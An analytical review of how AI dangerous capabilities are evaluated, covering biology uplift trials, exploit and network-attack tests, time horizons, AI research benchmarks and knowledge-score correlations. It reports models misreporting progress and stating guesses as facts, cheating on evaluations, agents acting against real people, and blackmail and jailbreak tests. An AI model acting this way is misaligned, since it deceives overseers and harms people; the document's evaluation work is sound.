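The models made no clear difference on the long-form virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' help on such tasks comes from finding the right source. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants.

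*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the two trials as a sign that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but success rates without a model also differed between the trials. Novices without models almost never answered a virology question correctly, which left room for a fivefold gain. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without a model, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the rate at most 1.8-fold. That limit doesn't explain the result in cloning, where only 18% succeeded without a model and models brought no gain.

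### What forecasters had expected

The laboratory result surprised most of the people the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

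| Group | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the ranking may not be reliable.

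The median forecaster expected models to slightly more than double the success rate. The trial's results are consistent with a relative increase of that size, but not with the 27% success rate that the same forecaster expected.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the result, the forecasters' median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

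The forecasters revised their estimate only slightly after such a large surprise, presumably because they saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. When they imagined a repeat of the trial with 25% of participants succeeding with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk.

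They predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in an actual repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. These figures may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

### Why didn't the models help more?

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a dish sterile or recognise a sick cell, which a written answer can't easily teach. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show these things. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped them.

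But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Cell culture is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the beginners managed it with no model and no teacher, and models appear to have helped most with this task. The models gave no advantage in cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and materials, even though a good enough model could have supplied that information in writing.

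Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a defence. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The pipetting and cell culture results support them on basic skills, because many people learned both within weeks. The low success rates for virus production and RNA measurement suggest that harder techniques remain a barrier, at least over eight weeks.

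In cloning, the participants' chat records show that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The model users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Beginners had little to check the models' answers against, so they could miss mistakes that a specialist might have noticed.

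SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later re-examined these conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They concluded that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. In one of their examples, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. If errors like these held people back in 2025, newer models should help beginners more, even if they are no better at teaching manual skills, but only another laboratory trial could show how much more.

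Some participants also made poor use of the models. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish or an instrument is an obvious thing to ask about. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against poor use as an explanation for the results, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

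The computer-based trial provides better evidence that people can fail to make full use of a model's abilities. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On most of the tests with data for both, the best model did better alone than with a novice. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring to the models was associated with higher scores. Copying the model's answer works on a test that the model usually gets right, but in cloning it would have meant ordering the wrong DNA.

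All of these explanations are probably partly true, and low statistical power adds to the uncertainty. Wrong advice has the most direct evidence, because the errors appear in the chat records and affected the one task where the models brought no gain.

### Would a real attacker do better?

The trial may understate what a determined person could achieve. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and couldn't study the tasks at home or seek help from other people, whereas an attacker might work for a year. But the trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to join the steps into a complete project. Most of these conditions applied to both groups, so their effect on the success rates is clearer than their effect on the difference between the groups.

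Poor use of the models, by contrast, lowers the result only in the model group. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, explains in the METR article that a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and participants may be slow to learn. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Righetti still thinks that the risk from AI in biology is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but says that trials can't be the only basis for assessing it.

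A second objection is that beginners are the wrong people to test. Someone with most of the necessary skills may be held back by a single gap, and a model could fill that gap long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. Evaluators who waited for beginners to succeed would then notice the danger late. Past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a government biodefence researcher.

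The argument for testing beginners is that there are many of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists would contain 0.2 on average. This assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is. The objection about timing also remains, because help for trained people would still come first.

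Reviewers disagree about who gains most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people in neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that it might seem this way because people can't recognise errors outside their own field.

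Laboratory trials with experts could settle some of this, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### Anthropic's exercises with people

Anthropic has tested how trained people perform with its 2026 models, but only on written work. The table covers its main biology exercises. Each result is a judgment about a document, and nobody tried the plan in a laboratory.

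| Model and exercise | Participants | What the graders scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, virus protocol | 12 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol | 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, on average |
| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 biologists with doctorates | Written plan | No plan both owed much to the model and seemed likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario | Five teams of three | Written plan | Every plan had critical gaps |
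| Mythos 5, defending crops | Six biologists, each with an AI expert | Written strategy | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1, defending crops | Five biologists, each with an AI expert | Written strategy | Specialist teams slightly ahead |
| Mythos 5.1, expert red teaming | Specialists in biology and chemistry | Written scenario | Median uplift in biology of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 |

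The virus protocol exercise is the closest to a controlled trial. Biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. They also did better on average than participants with the older Claude Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6 critical errors. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two critical errors, and Anthropic says that even a perfect one would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

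Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols by itself, and they averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore seem to have added little to the model's work. The groups are small, but the computer-based trial with novices had a similar result.

The crop exercise for Mythos 5 gave Anthropic its strongest single sign that a model might replace rare expertise. Pairs of people designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered disease of rice. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how generalists would have ranked against specialists without it. The graders also couldn't know whether any of the defences would protect rice.

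Anthropic admits that it couldn't physically test any of Mythos 5's biological designs before release. It also gave less weight to impressive results from short exercises because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. That seems reasonable, and the Active Site trial is one of the few pieces of direct evidence in biology for such a gap.

When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists regained a slight lead, though the best generalist team still beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were ahead on small technical points, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

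In the red teaming, a score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. Anthropic also had some of its STEM fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent. Graders rated their plans as only marginally feasible, and the fellows reported that they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask useful questions.

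Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its mistakes, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. This matches what happened in cloning and suggests that a model with a given error rate is more useful to a trained person than to a beginner. MCNAIR observes in an outside review that Anthropic's judgment about novel weapons depends mostly on exercises like these. That judgment therefore rests largely on expert opinions of documents.

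### Other evidence from the bench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come slightly closer to measuring physical results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is again a score for written work. AISI also had a selection of AI-generated protocols tried in a laboratory to check its scoring, but a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works for someone with training.

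Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, according to AISI's internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model. These studies tested physical lab work, and their results count against the idea that inexperience alone will stop people. But in the Active Site trial, some beginners succeeded at every task with only the internet, so the size of the uplift depends on how many would have succeeded without the model.

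## What do goal tests show in computer security and AI research?

A program can check whether a hacking attack worked, whereas Anthropic's biology exercises end with a document that an expert has to judge. Testers put a secret where the model shouldn't be able to reach it, and if the model returns the secret, the attack worked. They can run the test on copies of real software, which cost almost nothing and harm nobody when they break. Some AI research can also be checked automatically, since a computer can time how long a small language model takes to train. This is the main reason both fields moved from question sets to goal tests while biology still relies mostly on questions.

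### From questions to working exploits

Early cyber evaluations used questions. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge, includes multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. That same year, AISI described asking a model hundreds of automatically scored questions as a common way to assess it quickly. Evaluators also used capture-the-flag exercises, small puzzles in which the model breaks into a program to find a secret string. OpenAI has retired its set of these because its models score too high. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute cites the limits of such puzzles as a reason for building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps.

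Some tests fall between the puzzles and the ranges. They measure whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it. Sixteen checkpoints mark its progress, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code, so evaluators can tell a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. A program verifies each checkpoint. It also repeats the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass with an attack that happened to work once.

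Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 checkpoints when Anthropic gave it a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.6 when the testing software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Across both conditions, it built a complete exploit in 222 of 410 attempts (54%). GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

Astra's figure is almost twice as high, but the two companies scored their tests differently. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt succeeded completely. A model that succeeds in 54% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in five about 98% of the time (1 − 0.46⁵). Mythos 5.1 would probably score below 98% under OpenAI's method, because its failures are likely to cluster on the hardest flaws. Still, much of the gap between 54% and 100% may come from the difference in scoring.

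OpenAI also thinks memory may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. So a goal-achievement test can partly measure recall, as a quiz does. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

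ExploitGym is broader, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to use the flaw to run its own code and retrieve a secret that changes each time, and it gets no credit for partial progress. An AI judge reads the record to check that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Mythos 5.1 and Astra both did better than their predecessors, but their results can't be compared with each other because Anthropic limited the time for each attempt and OpenAI limited the tokens. Anthropic's runs also had a weakness, because the judge was the same model that had taken the test.

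Automated checks can be unreliable. OpenAI found that the public grading program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, couldn't accurately identify which flaw a model had triggered, so OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Two of Anthropic's own tests separate skills that a single score would mix together. In the first, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software, with no hints about where to look, and then turn it into an attack. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 all found a flaw in about 79% or 80% of trials, so an evaluator who counted only flaws would have seen almost no difference between them. But Mythos 5.1 gained full control on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

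The second test starts from crashes that an older Claude model had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 turned them into a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. But Anthropic ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the layer that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so the 98% success rate doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 can break into the browser people use. The rate is also so close to 100% that the test has little room to measure a better model.

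Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk. Models in this tier can help with known kinds of attack but can't complete a large operation without people. Models in the upper tier can carry out whole operations alone and develop new ways of attacking. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to the upper tier, but says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability".

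### How OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical

By contrast, OpenAI disclosed on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that its own then-unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

Exploit benchmarks alone couldn't have settled this, because most start from a known flaw and use only one part of a product. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. Astra received a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends, although human researchers working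 with an AI normally do both.

Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the released product, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This correction was useful because the first attack had met the stated goal against an easier target than the real one. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from ordinary user access to full control.

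Some inference is still needed, because one route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts reported on two. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran a broader test of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

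This is hard to reconcile with the results from OpenAI's experts. Elicitation may explain part of the difference, because Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular and OpenAI may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's decision still looks reasonable, because a single complete attack on the released version of a major browser is stronger evidence than many failures under tighter limits.

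### Attacks on a whole network

Breaking one program is rarely enough to take over an organisation, and AISI's ranges test whether a model can carry out the other steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, starting after the intruder has gained a foothold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

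The Last Ones is an easy target. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it has no active defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished it once in ten attempts.

AISI's hardest range so far removes the planted route and adds stronger security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got through in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

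| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, but only for this one network. Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. It makes it more plausible that the models would cope with a different network, though testing them on another range would be much better evidence. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models are Critical.

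These results call for some caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but an ordinary user couldn't expect the same help.

### Which real conditions the tests include

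| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and its patch | Checkpoints up to full control | The rest of the browser |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | A secret retrieved through that flaw | The search for a flaw |
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes | A secret read and copied | The browser's sandbox and other outer defences |
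| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Source code and a goal | A working attack on real software | An organisation defending the software |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a weak network | All 32 steps | Defenders, defensive software, any cost for noise |
| Zero Energy | A network with strong security controls | The whole attack | A security team that responds |

None of these tests includes people who notice an intruder and fight back. That could matter a great deal, because a competent security team would have plenty of time to react to an attack that takes 15 hours. Irregular's short exercises offer a hint of this. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but 52% in evasion, the skill that the ranges test least. AISI has been planning to add active defences to its ranges since at least May.

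More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because a real attacker would have it. After agents used that access to act against real people, the institute tightened its controls, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Time horizons

Exploits and ranges show whether a model can do particular things. METR's time horizon puts many different tasks on a single scale, the time skilled people need to complete them. METR runs a model on tasks of varying length and estimates the length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

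A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate the evaluator requires. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four and 4 to 1 at two. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is only two hours.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to hacking, using the 80% level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth in a year. The horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above AISI's trend.

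AISI could establish only a minimum for Mythos Preview's time horizon. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI set to keep results comparable with older models. Without that limit, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. Today's models are even stronger, so measuring their horizons precisely would require much longer tasks, and someone would have to pay experts to spend days on each one.

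The scale has other weaknesses. AISI timed people on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Other experts might also be faster or slower. Some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, and some long ones are easy, so human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. A horizon for self-contained hacking exercises also doesn't measure how a model would do against a defended network.

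METR assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and gave its conclusion as a judgment instead of a number of hours. It thinks the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 was much better than earlier Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual reasoning.

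METR's explanation is that models do especially well when a task has a clear measure of success and gives plenty of feedback. Much AI research lacks both. An experiment may be slow and expensive, and the researcher has to decide in advance whether it is worth running. This is a problem for goal-achievement tests in general, because evaluators like tasks that are easy to check, and those tasks are also easier for models.

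### When models outgrow the research tests

OpenAI still uses automated tests of AI research. One contains 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 and falls short of OpenAI's mark for High capability. In another, the model gets one graphics processor and tries to train a small language model faster. Its score is the share of the original training time it saves:

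score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes a little over a quarter of the original time. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier system. OpenAI has also dropped two older tests. Models were scoring close to the maximum on one, and some problems in the other turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions.

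As Anthropic's models passed the best human scores on such tests, the company largely replaced the tests with two broader questions: whether the models could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, and whether AI has doubled its pace of progress.

On replacement, staff found that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how much it has finished and ignores important instructions. It sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working, or destroys its own work. A short task with an automatic check could miss much of this, because the check catches errors so the model can try again, whereas in research a colleague has to catch them.

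CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, comes closer to the job. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. This is partly a knowledge test, since the score depends on a correct diagnosis. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model can't replace them. But the scores don't track usefulness very closely. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's general impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

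The question about pace is harder to answer, because Anthropic's measures lag behind events. In an earlier survey, in April, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. METR suspects that the staff's figure was too high. Even if it was right, both estimates could hold, because individual productivity can rise more than overall progress. If two thirds of the work went four times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, didn't speed up, the whole would go twice as fast.

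### Task success and finished work

A high score on a task can also come from a shortcut. In OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite, a model gets five hours and one graphics processor to improve an open-source language model on a given benchmark. The score runs from 0 for no improvement to 1 for matching a reference version that has already been through instruction training. But the model being tested could raise its score by training the language model on the benchmark's own test questions, which wouldn't make the language model better in general. OpenAI therefore has an AI judge look for such strategies, and cheating runs get 0.

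Even when a model succeeds without cheating, its success may not carry over to other work. In its findings for Anthropic, METR said it was plausible that the company had trained its models specifically for tasks like speeding up a small language model's training. If so, Mythos 5.1's impressive result on that task is weaker evidence of its general ability to do AI research.

Anthropic's biology testers found a related problem with Mythos 5.1. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported a source's conclusions, which an automatic check that every source exists would miss. It also tended to produce the same design however they prompted it, and it missed how errors compound over a long project. Better prompts and tools reduced these weaknesses somewhat, but gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained.

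The gap between a passed test and finished work may be smaller in hacking. A working exploit is close to a finished product, because it does its job as soon as it runs. But a large intrusion is more like a research project, since the attacker also has to choose targets, stay unnoticed and turn access into damage.

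## Do knowledge scores predict task success across models?

Running a model through a long task costs far more than asking it a question. *PACE* estimates that one bug fix from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while one question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, costs about half a cent. Evaluators could skip most of the expensive tests if cheap questions reliably predicted success at tasks. Cheap questions predict fairly well which of two models will do better, but they are less reliable for a model stronger than any tested before, and a ranking can't show whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

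### How PACE works

The researchers behind PACE collected results for 14 models on four agentic benchmarks and on about 44,000 questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks. They built a separate predictor for each agentic benchmark:

1. For every cheap question, they calculate how closely the models' results follow their ranking on the agentic benchmark.
2. They also calculate how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
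3. They pick 100 questions, some for their link to the agentic benchmark alone and the rest for both qualities together.
4. They fit weights to the questions, so that a weighted sum of each model's results comes close to its known agentic score.
5. To test the method, they leave out one model, repeat the selection and fitting with the other 13, and predict the missing model's score. They do this for all 14.

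An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score on it is partly luck. The researchers therefore fit the weights to many randomly resampled versions of each score. Without this step, the average error rises from 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

The table shows how well PACE predicted the models it had not seen. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the true order.

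| Agentic benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Picks the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing bugs reported with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

PACE costs less than 1% as much as running the agentic benchmarks in full, and roughly 1% as much as running a random sample of the agentic tasks large enough to match its accuracy.

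A small average error doesn't always mean that a method predicts well. The researchers also tried Lasso, a standard method that selects and weights the questions in one step. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's predictions were off by just 2.8 points on average, yet their rank correlation with the true order was only 0.15. That can only happen if most of the models' scores are close together, so PACE's error of 2.1 points on the same benchmark is a modest achievement. Such methods also overfit easily. Lasso's average error was 0.5 points on models it had been fitted to and 5.7 on models it hadn't, because with 44,000 questions and so few models, some questions will match the scores by chance.

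PACE selected few knowledge questions, although its pool contained thousands. Of the 100 questions it chose to predict GAIA scores, 37 test planning and 26 test whether a model follows precise instructions. Of the 100 it chose for SWE-bench Verified, which uses only text, 63 involve visual puzzles or screenshots of web pages. PACE attributes this to the visual questions separating the leading models most sharply, while most of the models can already handle questions about writing code. A question can therefore help predict success without testing any skill the task requires. PACE is good evidence that questions that are cheap to run can predict agentic scores, but weak evidence that knowledge questions can.

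### Does knowledge itself predict success?

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They gave each model one knowledge score, which combined its scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. They also had the models work as customer-service agents on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the shop's database in the right state.

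Across 20 models, the rank correlation between knowledge and task success was 0.60. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with more knowledge would be the better agent in about 71% of pairs. That is useful, but clearly worse than PACE's figures on its own benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also compared knowledge with two measures of safety. In one, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. In the other, the researchers sent the models 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They later repeated both comparisons with more models.

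| Outcome | Rank correlation with knowledge | With more models added |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Both negative figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with no relationship, though taken at face value they would mean that more knowledgeable models behave worse. Models with similar knowledge also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in only 19%. Knowledge seems to help predict what a model can do but to be of little use in predicting the model's propensities.

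The audit also compared recognising risk with acting safely. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe, while AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks itself. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.29 and +0.02, depending on how the researchers scored R-Judge. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that agents often fail to act on risks they can identify. R-Judge's official score is also a poor measure, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

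### Partial correlations, and the limits of 20 models

Two tests can correlate just because both depend on general ability. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with knowledge and they have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at about 0.49 with each other. A partial correlation removes this shared part. Wang and colleagues rank the models on both tests and on knowledge, predict each model's two test ranks from its knowledge rank, and check whether models that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do so on the other.

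After this adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks that could be run on most models had a clear relationship with customer-service success. The largest partial correlation was −0.23. AgentHarm correlated with resistance to jailbreaks (+0.72 across 19 models), but this is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

The study's failure to find some relationships is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because it was likely to miss all but strong ones. With 18 models, it had about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and the true correlation had to be about 0.62 for that chance to reach 80%. The positive result is also imprecise, since by a standard approximation a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even that range assumes the 20 models are independent, but several came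 from the same developer.

Correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models in the same study, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model groups drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. PACE also uses a small sample, 14 models, and reports its main results without margins of error.

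### Why scores rise together

Larger studies confirm that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores over a century ago and summarised it with a "general factor", a single number per person that accounts for much of the variation across tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Louis Zhu found that one factor explains 79% of the variation in the July 2026 scores of 96 model versions on 12 benchmarks, including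 tests of professional work and tool use.

A general factor is a statistical summary that several causes could produce, including scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found several abilities. The ability that explained the most shared variation, 33%, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and they design each model to improve on the last, often with known benchmarks in mind.

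Much of the agreement between scores comes from models improving over time. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost anything, so comparing models from different years inflates correlations, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Zhu also tried to predict scores on four tests of professional and agentic work, one at a time. Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation, and a model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%.

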